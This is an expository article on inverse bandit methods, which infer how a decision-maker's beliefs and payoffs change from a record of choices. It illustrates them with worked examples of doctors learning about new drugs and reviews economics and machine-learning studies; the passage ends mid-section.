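# Inverse bandit methods: inferring how a decision-maker's beliefs change from a record of choices

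## What it means to infer changing beliefs from choices

Inverse bandit methods are statistical procedures for estimating what a decision-maker believed at each point in a series of choices, from a record of the choices alone. They suit the study of people and organisations that learn as they make decisions, such as a doctor trying out a drug or a transplant centre deciding which patient gets which organ. Older methods for inferring motives from behaviour mostly assume that the decision-maker already knows what works, whereas inverse bandit methods assume that the decision-maker is still learning.

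A doctor sees one patient after another with the same complaint. She knows the standard drug well, but a new one has just come on the market, and she has no idea whether it is better or worse. For each patient she picks one of the two and sees how that patient does, but she never learns how the same patient would have done on the other. Years later an observer gets her files, which contain the patients' details and the prescriptions in date order. The observer wants to work out what she thought of the new drug in the first spring and what she thought of it by the following winter.

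### The doctor's problem in the terms of the field

The context is the set of features of a case that the doctor knows when she chooses, such as age and laboratory values. The reward is how good the result was by her own standards, and the files usually don't record it. Her belief is a probability distribution over how well the new drug works, and her updating rule is how she forms a new belief from an old one and a new experience. Her preference is how much she values each outcome, for instance how much nausea she would accept for a given gain in survival. Belief and preference both affect what she prescribes, but they can vary independently. For example, one doctor may know that the drug causes nausea and not much mind, while another minds a great deal but wrongly thinks that it causes none.

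"Belief" here means a belief about what treatments do. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) distinguishes this from a belief about a particular patient's condition. The patient's file contains the test results that change a diagnosis but not the rewards that change an opinion of a drug, so the opinion is harder to reconstruct.

The doctor's situation is a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a gambler who faces several levers with unknown payouts and can learn what a lever pays only by pulling it. In a contextual bandit, each case arrives independently of past choices, and the decision-maker sees only the reward of the chosen option. Independence would fail if the doctor treated one chronic patient for years, because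 this month's drug would affect the patient's condition next month. It roughly holds for a queue of new patients. Hüyük and colleagues argue that it also roughly holds for donor livers, since the arrival of an organ has little to do with who received the last one.

The clinician's choice today affects what she will know tomorrow, but not which patients she will see. Prescribing the drug that currently looks best is exploitation. Prescribing one she is unsure about, partly to learn about it, is exploration, and a sensible learner does some of both.

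### Working the example forwards

Let the standard drug's benefit be 0 and the new drug's net benefit over it be a fixed number the doctor does not know. Her initial belief about that number is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so she thinks the new drug is equally likely to be better or worse. Each patient's result is the true benefit plus random noise of variance 1. Suppose the true benefit is 0.5 and the results she has seen so far also average 0.5.

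For normal distributions Bayes' rule comes down to adding up precisions, a precision being 1 divided by a variance. Her first belief has precision 1, and each patient on the new drug adds another 1. After n such patients the precision is n + 1, and the variance of her belief is 1/(n + 1). The new mean is the average of the old mean and the data, each weighted by its precision:

mean = (1 × 0 + n × 0.5) / (n + 1) = 0.5n / (n + 1)

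After one patient on the new drug, the rule gives 0.5/2 = 0.25, and after three it gives 1.5/4 = 0.375. A patient on the standard drug doesn't change the belief. Hüyük and colleagues use the same rule with many features at once, and the features of the chosen option determine which parts of the belief a result can change. The two-drug case has one feature, which is 1 for the new drug and 0 for the standard one.

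To prescribe, the doctor needs a rule for choosing as well as a rule for updating her beliefs. Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, means choosing each option with the probability that one believes it to be the best. She can do this by drawing one value at random from her current belief and prescribing the new drug if the value is above 0. The chance that she prescribes it is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the ratio of her belief's mean to its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), so the ratio is 0.5n/√(n + 1).

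| Patients treated with the new drug | Mean of belief | Variance of belief | Mean ÷ standard deviation | Chance of choosing the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.444 | 1/9 | 1.33 | 91% |
| 24 | 0.48 | 1/25 | 2.40 | 99% |

Between the third patient and the twenty-fourth, the mean of her belief rises by only about a tenth of a point, yet the new drug goes from 77% of her prescriptions to 99%. Most of that increase comes from her growing certainty. If her uncertainty had stayed where it was after three patients, a mean of 0.48 would have raised the share only to 83%. An observer therefore cannot infer how good she thought the drug was from the share of prescriptions alone. Russo and colleagues give a sharper example. A learner has two options that she has tried very often, with expected success rates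 of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third that she has hardly tried, also with an expected success rate of 0.4. Posterior sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, even though the second and third have the same expected value.

Russo and colleagues trace posterior sampling to a 1933 proposal for allocating patients in clinical trials, and *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives "probability matching" as another name for it. Doctors presumably do not use random numbers to choose a prescription, but the observer only has to assume, perhaps wrongly, that a doctor's choices vary roughly as the rule predicts.

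Other ways of choosing produce different records. A greedy doctor always prescribes the drug with the higher mean in her belief. Suppose the two drugs are tied, and she tries the new one on her first patient and gets a result of −0.6. Her mean for the new drug drops to −0.3 and she goes back to the standard drug. Prescribing the standard drug gives her no information about the new one, so she never returns to it. If the new drug's true benefit is 0.5, about 31% of greedy doctors who try it first would get a result below zero and abandon the better drug after one patient. After a first result of −0.6, a doctor who followed posterior sampling would still prescribe the new drug about 34% of the time, which would give her the chance to correct her belief. In simulations by Russo and colleagues with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the greedy learner also did not always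 settle on the best one.

### Reading a learner as someone who already knows

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring motives from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward, while the inverse method takes observed behaviour and looks for the reward under which it would be the best available. Most versions allow for random mistakes by assuming that the person usually takes the better option, and takes it more reliably the larger its advantage. The observer then picks the reward that makes the record of choices most probable. These methods assume that the person knows what each option is worth to them and that their behaviour, apart from mistakes, stays the same throughout.

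Suppose an observer who works this way studies the files of a more sceptical doctor. Her first belief about the new drug has mean −1 and variance 1, and everything else is as before. At the start she prescribes the new drug 16% of the time. After eight patients on it, with results averaging 0.5, her mean is (−1 + 4)/9 = 0.33 and she prescribes it 84% of the time. The observer uses a common form of the slip model, in which the log-odds of choosing an option equal its advantage. He infers from her early choices that the new drug is worth −1.7 to her, and from her later ones that it is worth +1.7. He has mistaken her early ignorance for dislike and her later confidence for a strong liking, though the benefit was 0.5 all along and her values never changed. If he pools the whole record, he gets a figure in between, which describes her at only one moment during the change.

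Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warn in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that if a person keeps failing to choose something for a systematic reason, an observer who treats the failures as random error may conclude that the person does not want it. They instead model the systematic reasons, including false beliefs, and infer these together with the preferences. In one of their cases, a walker takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café on a day when a noodle shop is closed. The route is good evidence of a taste for noodles if the walker thought the shop was open, but otherwise it is no evidence about noodles.

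A learner whose beliefs change with every case is more complicated than a walker with one false belief. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies such a learner and calls the problem of recovering rewards from her choices alone the "inverse bandit". The paper also analyzes an assistant who cannot see any rewards and replaces her choices with the option she has picked most often. If she already knows which option is best and only slips now and then, the assistant makes only finitely many mistakes on average. If she is a greedy learner facing one known option and one unknown one, like the doctor, she and the assistant can settle permanently on the worse option. Her early errors may not average out over a long record as random slips do, because they affect what she observes next.

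### Payoff, belief and preference

The observer with the doctor's files might want to infer any of three quantities. The first is the true payoff, which is 0.5 here. In the general model, this is the true reward parameter ρ_env, the fixed weights that link a case's features to the reward actually obtained. The second is the belief trajectory, β_1 to β_T, with one belief for each of the T cases. The first doctor's trajectory begins at mean 0 and variance 1 and reaches mean 0.48 and variance 1/25 after two dozen patients on the new drug. Hüyük and colleagues describe the true parameter as what the decision-maker ought to be pursuing and the trajectory as what she appears to be pursuing at each moment. "Ought" here means by her own standards, since the reward is her own.

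The true payoff depends on the doctor's preferences as well as on the drug. Suppose the payoff of 0.5 consists of relief worth 0.7 to the doctor minus 0.2 for side effects. A colleague who minds side effects twice as much gets 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 from the same drug and the same patients. How heavily a doctor weighs side effects is her preference, the remaining quantity an observer might want to infer. In the two-drug example, the single number for net benefit already includes this preference, so a doctor who came to think the side effects rarer and a doctor who came to mind them less could write the same prescriptions.

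Which of these the observer should estimate depends on what the estimate is for. Someone building a program to copy the doctor needs none of them and can use imitation learning, which fits a rule from contexts to prescriptions. If trained on the early files, the program would reproduce the mistakes she made out of ignorance as well as her good decisions. Apprenticeship learning aims to do as well as she does, or better, and for that the true payoff is enough. A program given the net benefit of 0.5 would prescribe the new drug from the first patient on. Neither method is much use to a health authority that wants to find out whether doctors responded to a trial published in a given year, because that requires the trajectory of their beliefs.

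Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, argue that describing behaviour is an aim in its own right. They borrow three categories from decision analysis: normative work sets out ideal behaviour, prescriptive work tries to move people closer to it, and descriptive work records what they do now, measured against the ideal. Prescriptive work depends on descriptive work because people can't correct a bias they haven't located. In their framework, the observer writes down a model of how a decision-maker turns information into action, fixes some of its parameters by assumption, and estimates the others by finding the values whose simulated behaviour comes closest to the record. Some parameters must be fixed because, as they point out, an observer who assumes nothing about the decision-maker can learn nothing useful from behaviour alone.

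They tested the idea on simulated clinicians who order tests for a disease and stop when they are ready to give a diagnosis. Each test was right 70% of the time and deducted 1 point; a correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 36. One clinician overreacted to evidence. Another read the evidence correctly but settled for too little of it. Both diagnosed the disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased clinician would have waited for a third. From their records, inverse reinforcement learning estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a right one for the first clinician and 2.6 times for the second. The true ratio was 3.6 for both. Two different errors of judgement therefore both appeared as a lower concern about misdiagnosis, which neither clinician had.

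The framework's own estimates did distinguish the two clinicians, but the investigators supplied the true costs and gains, estimated only the biases, and fitted the same model that had generated the simulated records. An observer of real clinicians can't be sure of knowing the true costs and gains or of using the right model. Jarrett and colleagues also fitted the model to records of 1,737 patients from a long-running Alzheimer's study, using assumed figures for the cost of a brain scan and the value of a confident diagnosis. On their scale, a larger number means a more neutral reading of the evidence and a smaller one means more optimism. The estimate was 3.86 over all patients, about 602 for those who carried a genetic risk factor and about 2,265 for those over 75. They call this an "as-if" interpretation, meaning that the clinicians ordered scans as if they had that degree of optimism.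 They don't claim to have found what the clinicians actually thought. Hüyük and colleagues interpret a belief trajectory the same way, as a description of how a decision-maker is in effect behaving, which may differ from what she would have said if asked.

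## Economists' models of doctors learning about new drugs

Economists used models of learning long before machine-learning researchers took up the inverse problem. According to *Learning Models*, a survey of the field by Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), labour economists used them in 1979 and 1984 to study how workers and firms find out whether a job suits them, and marketing researchers applied them to buyers of unfamiliar products in 1988. Prescribing later became a common application. A new drug's effects are uncertain, doctors prescribe it repeatedly, and health systems keep dated records of the prescriptions.

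### The standard model

The standard model has the normal beliefs and noisy results of the two-drug example, but the variances no longer have to equal 1. The decision-maker's prior, or first belief, about an unknown quality Q has mean m₀ and variance V₀, and each use of the product gives her a signal, which is Q plus noise of variance s². After n signals x₁ to xₙ, her new variance and mean are:

Vₙ = 1 / (1/V₀ + n/s²)

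mₙ = Vₙ × (m₀/V₀ + (x₁ + … + xₙ)/s²)

Only the number of signals and their total matter, so a good result from last winter counts as much as one from last week. Two doctors with the same prior and the same drug will form different opinions if one happens to see better results early on.

In studies of drugs, Q can be the drug's average quality across patients, in which case a doctor can use what she learns from one patient when treating the next. Q can also be the drug's match with one patient, meaning how well it suits that person, in which case what she learns applies only to that patient.

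The choice rule includes a random term for passing tastes, which the observer can't see. Under the usual assumption about that term's distribution, the probability of choosing an option is exp(W) for that option divided by the sum of exp(W) over all options, where W is the option's value to the decision-maker. Economists call a greedy decision-maker myopic, and her W includes only the expected payoff of the current choice. A forward-looking decision-maker's W also includes what she expects to gain later from the information the choice provides.

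Suppose the doctor has two patients left to treat. She expects the new drug to be worth −0.1 against 0 for the standard one, and her belief and the noise both have variance 1. A myopic doctor would give both patients the standard drug. If she tries the new drug on the first patient, she expects to lose 0.1, but she can use it again after a good result and go back to the standard drug after a bad one. Having that choice is worth about 0.23 on average for the second patient, which is more than the expected loss, so trying the new drug is better overall. After eight patients on the new drug, her variance would be 1/9. With the same mean, one more result would be worth only about 0.01, so she would stop experimenting. A doctor who uses posterior sampling also explores less as she becomes more certain, but she doesn't calculate what the information is worth.

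Risk aversion discourages experimenting. A doctor who dislikes uncertainty about the result will favour the drug she knows even when she expects both drugs to work equally well. Ching and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell from choices alone how strong risk aversion and the incentive to experiment are, and can only separate the two by assuming a particular model.

Forward-looking models are also much harder to compute. The usual method starts at an imagined last decision, where learning can no longer improve later choices, and works backwards one decision at a time. It needs a value for every combination of beliefs the decision-maker might hold, and there are far too many to compute them all. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, therefore computed the values for a sample of combinations and interpolated the rest.

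### Averaging over results the observer never sees

Suppose the first doctor from the two-drug example, choosing by posterior sampling, gave her first patient the new drug. She would give it to the second patient 34% of the time after a result of −0.6 and 87% of the time after a result of 1.6. The observer doesn't know which result she saw, but he can assume a true benefit, work out how probable each result would have been, and average her chance of prescribing the new drug again over the possible results. That average is 61% if the true benefit is 0.5 and 39% if it is −0.5, so two prescriptions of the new drug in a row are about 1.6 times as probable with a true benefit of 0.5 as with one of −0.5.

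For a longer record the observer can't average one result at a time, because each result affects every later choice. He has to average over whole histories of results, and forty prescriptions mean an integral in forty dimensions. Economists approximate it by simulation. The computer draws an imaginary history of results, works out the beliefs the doctor would have had at each step, and multiplies together the probabilities of the choices she really made. It repeats this for D histories and takes the average:

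likelihood of the record ≈ (1/D) × Σ over histories [ Π over prescriptions P(recorded choice | beliefs in that history) ]

The observer then looks for the priors, noise and tastes that make the full set of records most probable. In a forward-looking model, they must solve the planning problem again for each set of values they try.

These models mainly describe a population of doctors: how uncertain they were at the start, how noisy their evidence was, and how much they disliked risk. The path of any one doctor's beliefs remains uncertain, because the method averages over all the results she might have seen. B-ICB, the Bayesian algorithm for inverse contextual bandits, also assumes normally distributed beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, but it is designed to infer how an individual's beliefs changed.

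### Detergent as the template

Later work on drugs followed the example of Erdem and Keane's *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a study of laundry detergent. It used records from 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 51 weeks. Devices on the televisions logged which advertisements each household had seen. Three of the seven brands were new, so buyers differed in how familiar they were with the brands. In the model, buyers get noisy signals of a brand's quality from using it and from seeing advertisements. Buyers are myopic in one version of the model and forward-looking in the other.

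According to a summary by Ching and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 1996 paper, both versions of the learning model fitted the purchases better than a conventional model that represented loyalty as a weighted average of past purchases. On a standard score where lower is better, the results were 7,531 for the conventional model, 7,384 for the myopic learning model and 7,378 for the forward-looking one. Buyers were averse to risk, had fairly firm opinions of new brands before trying them, and learned much more from using a detergent than from advertisements for it. These findings gave an economic explanation of brand loyalty, in which people stay with a brand partly because they know what they are getting.

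The evidence that buyers planned ahead was much weaker than the evidence that they learned. Erdem and Keane tried to estimate the discount factor, the weight a buyer puts on next week's benefits relative to this week's, and got 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02. That estimate is consistent both with buyers who care as much about next year as about today and with buyers who value a benefit a year away at only about an eighth of one today. They fixed the discount factor at 0.995. They also couldn't determine what buyers had expected of the brands beforehand, so they set the average prior equal to the brands' average true quality.

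### A new anti-ulcer drug

*An empirical model of learning and patient spillovers in new drug entry* (Coscelli and Shum, 2004) studies how doctors learned about omeprazole, then a new kind of anti-ulcer drug, using their complete prescription histories over three years. In the model, doctors update their beliefs about omeprazole's quality, relative to the older drugs, after seeing how it works on their patients. How much a doctor learns from a patient can depend on the diagnosis, and a result in one condition can change the doctor's opinion of the drug in another.

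As Ching and colleagues describe the model, omeprazole has four uses, including heartburn and peptic ulcer, and a doctor sees a signal only for the condition she is treating. Bayes' rule still lets her update her beliefs about the other uses. Suppose her beliefs about the drug's value for heartburn and for ulcers each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the noise in the signal has variance 1. If a heartburn patient's result is 1 point better than she expected, her mean for heartburn rises by 0.5 and her mean for ulcers by 0.3. An observer who studied only her ulcer patients would not see why she had changed her mind.

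Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, studied the other kind of learning, in which doctor and patient find out together which drug suits that patient. They used the anti-ulcer prescriptions of a 10% sample of patients aged 15 to 85 in the Rome area from 1990 to 1992. They dropped patients who might have started treatment before the records began, and patients who received different drugs within a single month, because the order of those drugs was unknown. That left 34,972 patients and 98,634 prescriptions. More than half of the patients received only one prescription, so most of the information about learning comes from a minority with longer treatments.

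In Crawford and Shum's model, each drug has two unknown match values for each patient, one for relieving symptoms and one for curing the illness. The first affects how the patient feels now, and the second affects the chance that she recovers and needs no more prescriptions. The model is therefore not a pure bandit, because today's drug affects whether there will be a next visit. Doctors also make an initial diagnosis that the observer can't see. The model represents it with four types of patient, who differ in how likely they are to recover and in how well each drug tends to suit them.

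They found that learning was fast. For the most common type of patient, who had mild illness, the variance of the belief about how ranitidine (Zantac, the market leader) affects symptoms fell from 2.48 to 0.70 after one prescription, a drop of about 72%. Applying the same formula to their estimates gives a smaller drop, about 57%, for famotidine, the drug with the noisiest signals.

They also found that patients were averse to risk, and the two findings together explain why patients rarely switched. Leaving out price and passing tastes, a patient's expected payoff from a drug in the current period is

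−exp(−r × m + ½ × r² × (s² + V))

where m and V are the mean and variance of the belief about relief, s² is the noise and r measures risk aversion, which they estimated at 0.99. With their figures for the mild type, ranitidine starts at −2.19 and omeprazole at −2.52. Suppose a patient takes ranitidine and gets a signal of 0, well below the 0.93 she expected. Her mean drops to 0.27, yet her expected payoff from ranitidine rises to −1.77, because the fall in uncertainty outweighs the bad news. On this measure alone, the signal would have to be below about −0.5 before omeprazole looked better. A patient can therefore be disappointed in a drug and become more attached to it.

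Crawford and Shum then simulated outcomes under other conditions. Average utility was −28.7 with learning as estimated, −26.4 if patients knew their match values from the start, and −30.6 if they had to keep taking the first drug. They conclude that learning "dramatically" reduces the utility lost to uncertainty. The effect seems more modest in their own figures, where learning closes a little under half of the gap between having to keep taking the first drug and knowing the match values from the start.

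### Five points on a belief trajectory

For most drugs, Crawford and Shum assume rational expectations, meaning that doctors' prior beliefs match the actual spread of match values among patients. That was implausible for omeprazole, which had only just come on the market, so they let its prior means vary by half-year and applied the assumption only to the last half-year. Their estimates for patients of the mild type follow, with standard errors in brackets.

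| Period | Prior mean, relief of symptoms | Prior mean, curative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jun–Dec 1990 | 0.805 (0.258) | −0.007 (0.011) |
| Jan–Jun 1991 | 0.910 (0.285) | −0.001 (0.012) |
| Jul–Dec 1991 | 0.722 (0.237) | 0.015 (0.016) |
| Jan–Jun 1992 | 0.979 (0.301) | 0.013 (0.017) |
| Jul–Dec 1992 | 0.928 (0.287) | 0.015 (0.005) |

Crawford and Shum interpret this as growing optimism about omeprazole, especially as a cure, which conferences and journal articles might have produced. The series of estimates is close to the belief trajectory that an inverse bandit method would estimate, though it describes doctors in general and has only five points. The evidence for growing optimism is weak, because the estimates for symptoms go up and down and the first four for the curative effect are all within one standard error of zero. Even with data on almost 35,000 patients, an observer can say that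 doctors probably came to think better of the drug, but not when.

### Telling belief, noise, caution and taste apart

A patient who stays with one drug may like it, or may be afraid to try another. To tell such explanations apart, economists compare people who have had more opportunity to learn with those who have had less.

The observer estimates tastes from the choices of the most experienced households. A household that has used every detergent many times has little left to learn, so its choices reflect what it thinks the brands are worth. Given these values, the observer can learn about priors, noise and risk aversion from how inexperienced households choose differently.

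Crawford and Shum use the order of prescriptions in a similar way. A doctor's first prescription for a patient depends mostly on her prior, so the drugs' shares of first prescriptions help to estimate the prior means. Late in a long treatment, her choice depends mostly on how well each drug has suited that patient. If all patients of a type reacted alike, late shares would equal early ones, so the difference between them helps to measure how much patients vary. How quickly the chance of switching falls with each further use of a drug indicates the amount of noise, and the overall reluctance to switch measures risk aversion.

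Separating risk aversion from learning depends heavily on assuming rational expectations, meaning that priors are right on average. The first signal is then as likely to be good news as bad, so without risk aversion, patients should be no more likely on average to choose a drug after trying it than before. In the Rome data they were much more likely to, and Crawford and Shum attribute the difference to risk aversion.

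Doctors who are too pessimistic about a drug would produce the same pattern. If they expected −1 from a drug whose true average is 0.5, like the sceptical doctor in the two-drug example, most first results would be better than they expected. Repeat prescriptions would then rise even if the doctors didn't mind risk. An observer who assumed that the doctors' priors were right would mistake their pessimism for caution. That assumption is reasonable for ranitidine, which doctors had been prescribing since 1981, but for a new drug it presupposes much of what an observer studying doctors' beliefs is trying to find out.

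Diagnosis raises a similar difficulty. If a doctor can tell from her examination that a patient will do well on ranitidine, she will prescribe it at every visit, and the observer will see persistence that has nothing to do with learning. The model includes four patient types to account for this. In a simulation where doctors couldn't tell the types apart, average utility dropped to −31.9, a bigger loss than from having to stay with the first drug. The model evidently needs to include what doctors know before they prescribe, but the observer has to infer that knowledge from the same prescriptions.

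Crawford and Shum had a partial record of outcomes as well as choices, because they took the end of a patient's prescriptions as a sign of recovery. They assumed that a drug's curative effect acts only on recovery and its symptomatic effect only on how the patient feels, so they could estimate the first largely from how long treatments lasted and the second from which drugs doctors chose. They also treated doctor and patient as a single decision-maker acting in the patient's interest, so they could not tell a doctor who prescribed ranitidine out of habit, or to please a sales representative, from one who thought it best for the patient.

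### Doctors who learn at different speeds

Doctors may also differ in how readily they change their minds. *Heterogeneous Learning and the Targeting of Marketing Communication for New Products* (Narayanan and Manchanda, 2009) allows for different rates of learning about a new product, so people differ in how they respond to marketing, and each person's response changes as she learns. Much of the marketing for new drugs is "detailing", the industry's term for sales representatives' visits to doctors.

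The updating formula shows how such differences would appear in a record. Suppose the noise variance is half the prior variance for a fast learner and five times the prior variance for a slow learner. On average, the first signal moves the fast learner 67% of the way from her prior to the truth, and the fourth moves her another 3% of that distance. For the slow learner, the figures are 17% and 7%. Early evidence therefore changes the fast learner's prescriptions more than the slow learner's, but later evidence changes them less. An observer who assumed that all doctors learn at the same speed would get both trajectories wrong.

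The path of the mean of a doctor's belief depends only on the ratio of the noise to the prior variance. She may learn slowly because she was confident to begin with or because she distrusts the evidence, and her average opinion follows the same path either way. Only choices that also depend on her uncertainty, through risk aversion or experimentation, can distinguish the two explanations. According to Ching and colleagues, Narayanan and Manchanda had to assume myopic decision-makers to estimate a continuous range of learning speeds, so they could not use experimentation to make this distinction.

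Some doctors may not follow Bayes' rule. Ching and colleagues describe a study of asthma drugs by Camacho, Donkers and Stremersch, who suspected that doctors pay special attention to patients who have just switched treatment. They estimated that feedback from these patients counted 7 to 10 times as much as feedback from others. The standard Bayesian model counts every patient's result equally, so an observer who used it would misjudge which patients had changed a doctor's mind.

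Doctors also learn from each other, and an observer with one doctor's files can't see those conversations. In a preliminary draft, *Knowledge Diffusion Through Networks*, Allen, Bilir and colleagues (2019) modeled this as Bayesian learning on a social network. They estimated the model on the monthly cholesterol-drug prescriptions of more than 50,000 US physicians from 2000 to 2010. In their estimates, the improvement in doctors' choices over time depended strongly on the network, and strengthening the strongest links had a particularly large effect.

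### Other explanations for the same record

Ching and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't prove that anybody learned. They rely on the econometrician Gary Chamberlain's result that an observer who allows people to differ in sufficiently complicated ways can always explain the data without supposing that past choices affect later ones. A doctor who tries a drug and then stays with it may have learned that it works, or she may be the type of doctor who would have prescribed drugs in that order anyway. The observer therefore has to restrict how people can differ before he can infer learning from their choices. The more specific ambiguity between beliefs and values adds to the difficulty.

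Even if past choices affect current ones, learning is only one possible reason. People also repeat choices out of habit or to avoid the trouble of switching. With groceries, stockpiling is another possible reason, and when researchers fitted a learning model and a stockpiling model to essentially the same purchases, the two fitted about equally well. One remedy is to add the previous choice to a learning model as an extra term and interpret its effect as a switching cost. Ching and colleagues are sceptical of this because the term would also pick up any tendency to give recent results more weight than Bayes' rule does.

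Simple tests for learning are hard to interpret too. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that the last purchase influenced experienced buyers of margarine and frozen orange juice as much as inexperienced ones. They took this as evidence against learning, because the effect of learning should fade with experience. Ching and colleagues reply that a first trial can lower a buyer's opinion as easily as raise it, so the influence of the last purchase needn't start large and then decline.

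Whether doctors experiment deliberately is even less certain. In the Rome data, patients with eight prescriptions switched drugs 10.0% of the time at the second prescription, 8.8% at the third and 3.1% at the fourth, before the rate rose again. Crawford and Shum say the early switching suggests experimentation, but a myopic doctor would also switch after a bad first result. Their estimates also assume that doctors plan ahead, because they fixed the discount factor at 0.95.

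Chintagunta, Goettler and Kim (2012) looked for more direct evidence among doctors who had not yet had a sales visit about a new drug. Those who would later receive more visits were less likely to prescribe the drug at this stage, as if they were waiting to learn about it without risk to a patient. Ching and colleagues suggest instead that representatives may spend more time on sceptical doctors, who would have prescribed less anyway.

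Ching and colleagues recommend more data about the learning itself, such as people's stated opinions or the results they saw. Chintagunta, Jing and Jin (2009) had patients' diaries of how they did on a new class of painkillers, so they could observe some of the signals that other studies had to average over. Chan, Narasimhan and Xie (2012) had the reasons people gave for switching drugs, either side effects or lack of effect. This let them estimate beliefs about effectiveness and side effects separately, and they found that sales visits reduced uncertainty about effectiveness more than uncertainty about side effects.

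## Recovering true payoffs from someone who is still learning

Economists estimate a drug's true quality together with doctors' priors, noise and caution, because all of these affect what doctors prescribe. Since 2019, machine-learning researchers have also worked on the narrower problem of inferring from a learner's choices which options are really best, without tracking her beliefs.

A learner's record can be more useful for recovering true payoffs than an expert's. If a doctor already knows that the new drug is better and always prescribes it, the observer can tell that the standard drug is worse, but not by how much. A doctor who is still learning prescribes both for a while, and when she stops prescribing one may depend on how much better the other is.

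### Rewards from successive improvements

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine a visitor who watches a friend learn a board game. He doesn't speak her language, so she can't explain the rules, but he can see which moves she keeps and which she gives up. If he assumes she is improving, he can work out what the aim of the game must be for those changes to be improvements, and he may then find a strategy that beats hers.

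Their setting is wider than a bandit, because an action can change the state in which the learner makes her next choice. They assume that she gets each new policy, π₂, from the previous one, π₁, by a "soft improvement":

π₂(action | state) ∝ exp(Q₁(state, action) / κ)

Q₁ is the total reward she can expect if she takes the action now and follows the old policy afterwards, including a small bonus for keeping her choices varied. κ sets how random her choices are. Multiplying the logarithm of her new policy, π₂, by κ gives Q₁ up to a constant for each state. The observer can use the two policies to calculate how much of Q₁ comes from later steps, then subtract that to get the reward for the action itself. The result may differ from the true reward by a "shaping" term, which adds a value assigned to the current state and subtracts the discounted value assigned to the next, but this doesn't change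 which policy is best.

In a small grid world, a random policy scored −19.7, and the policy after one improvement step scored 0.72. Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward from these two policies and trained a program on it that got the best possible score, 5.68. In this test, the observer knew both policies exactly and the rules of the grid. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 actions after each update and assumed the wrong κ. The program still outscored three of four kinds of learner, but on average it scored slightly lower than the fourth, 3.65 against 3.99.

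They also tried simulated robots, on a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and her last scores 1. The program scored 1.40 to 1.54 on three robots and −0.99 on a fourth, which hops and often falls over early in training. Scores above 1 were possible because they had stopped each learner before she reached her best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes, instead of soft improvement, that the learner changes her policy in small steps in the direction that raises her expected reward. The observer estimates her policy at each stage, then looks for the reward weights and step sizes that explain the changes.

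Soft improvement describes the doctor poorly. Her patients arrive independently, so there are no later steps to consider and Q₁ is the benefit of the drug. The formula gives the same π₂ whatever π₁ was, so she would reach her final habits in a single update. The learner in this model improves by working out the consequences of the true rewards, whereas the doctor has to find out what the rewards are. Her choices can also get worse, for instance when a good drug fails on its first two patients, and an observer who assumed every change was an improvement would then draw the wrong conclusion.

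### Assuming the wrong kind of learner

Chan and colleagues study an inverse bandit problem in which the learner has to discover the rewards. To solve it, the observer needs a model of her strategy, which is the rule she uses to make each choice based on her past choices and rewards. They tested what happens when that model is wrong.

In the experiments, a simulated learner chooses among four options, each of which pays 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The observer initially treats every possible value of each probability as equally likely. In one test, the observer sees five choices and estimates the payoffs. In another, an assistant who can override the learner's choices tries to raise the learner's total reward over 50 rounds. The table compares an observer and an assistant who model the learner correctly with ones who assume the learner is an expert who occasionally makes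 mistakes. An accuracy of 0 means the estimate is no better than the observer's starting point.

| Learner's strategy | Accuracy, correct model | Accuracy, expert model | Change in reward, correct model | Change in reward, expert model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
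| Upper credible limit (favours uncertain options) | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (near-optimal planning) | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed the learner was an expert estimated the payoffs less accurately than if he had seen no choices. An assistant that made the same assumption lowered the reward of four of the five. Knowing that the learner was still learning didn't always help if the assistant assumed the wrong strategy. An assistant trained to help a posterior sampler lowered the mostly greedy learner's reward by 2.18. The safest assumption was that the learner was mostly greedy, which raised the reward of every learner except the near-optimal planner.

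Even with the correct model, five choices by a posterior sampler contained almost no information about the payoffs. The win-stay-lose-shift learner was the easiest to infer payoffs from. She repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0, so each choice reveals the last reward. On her own she does badly, because she never settles on the best option. With an assistant who understood her strategy, her regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option) fell to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

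### Measuring a payoff gap by when the learner gives up

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, worked out how precisely an observer can estimate payoffs from one learner's choices. Their bandits have no contexts, so the options are the same every time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change what the learner does, so the observer must either already know the best payoff or estimate only how far each option's payoff falls below it.

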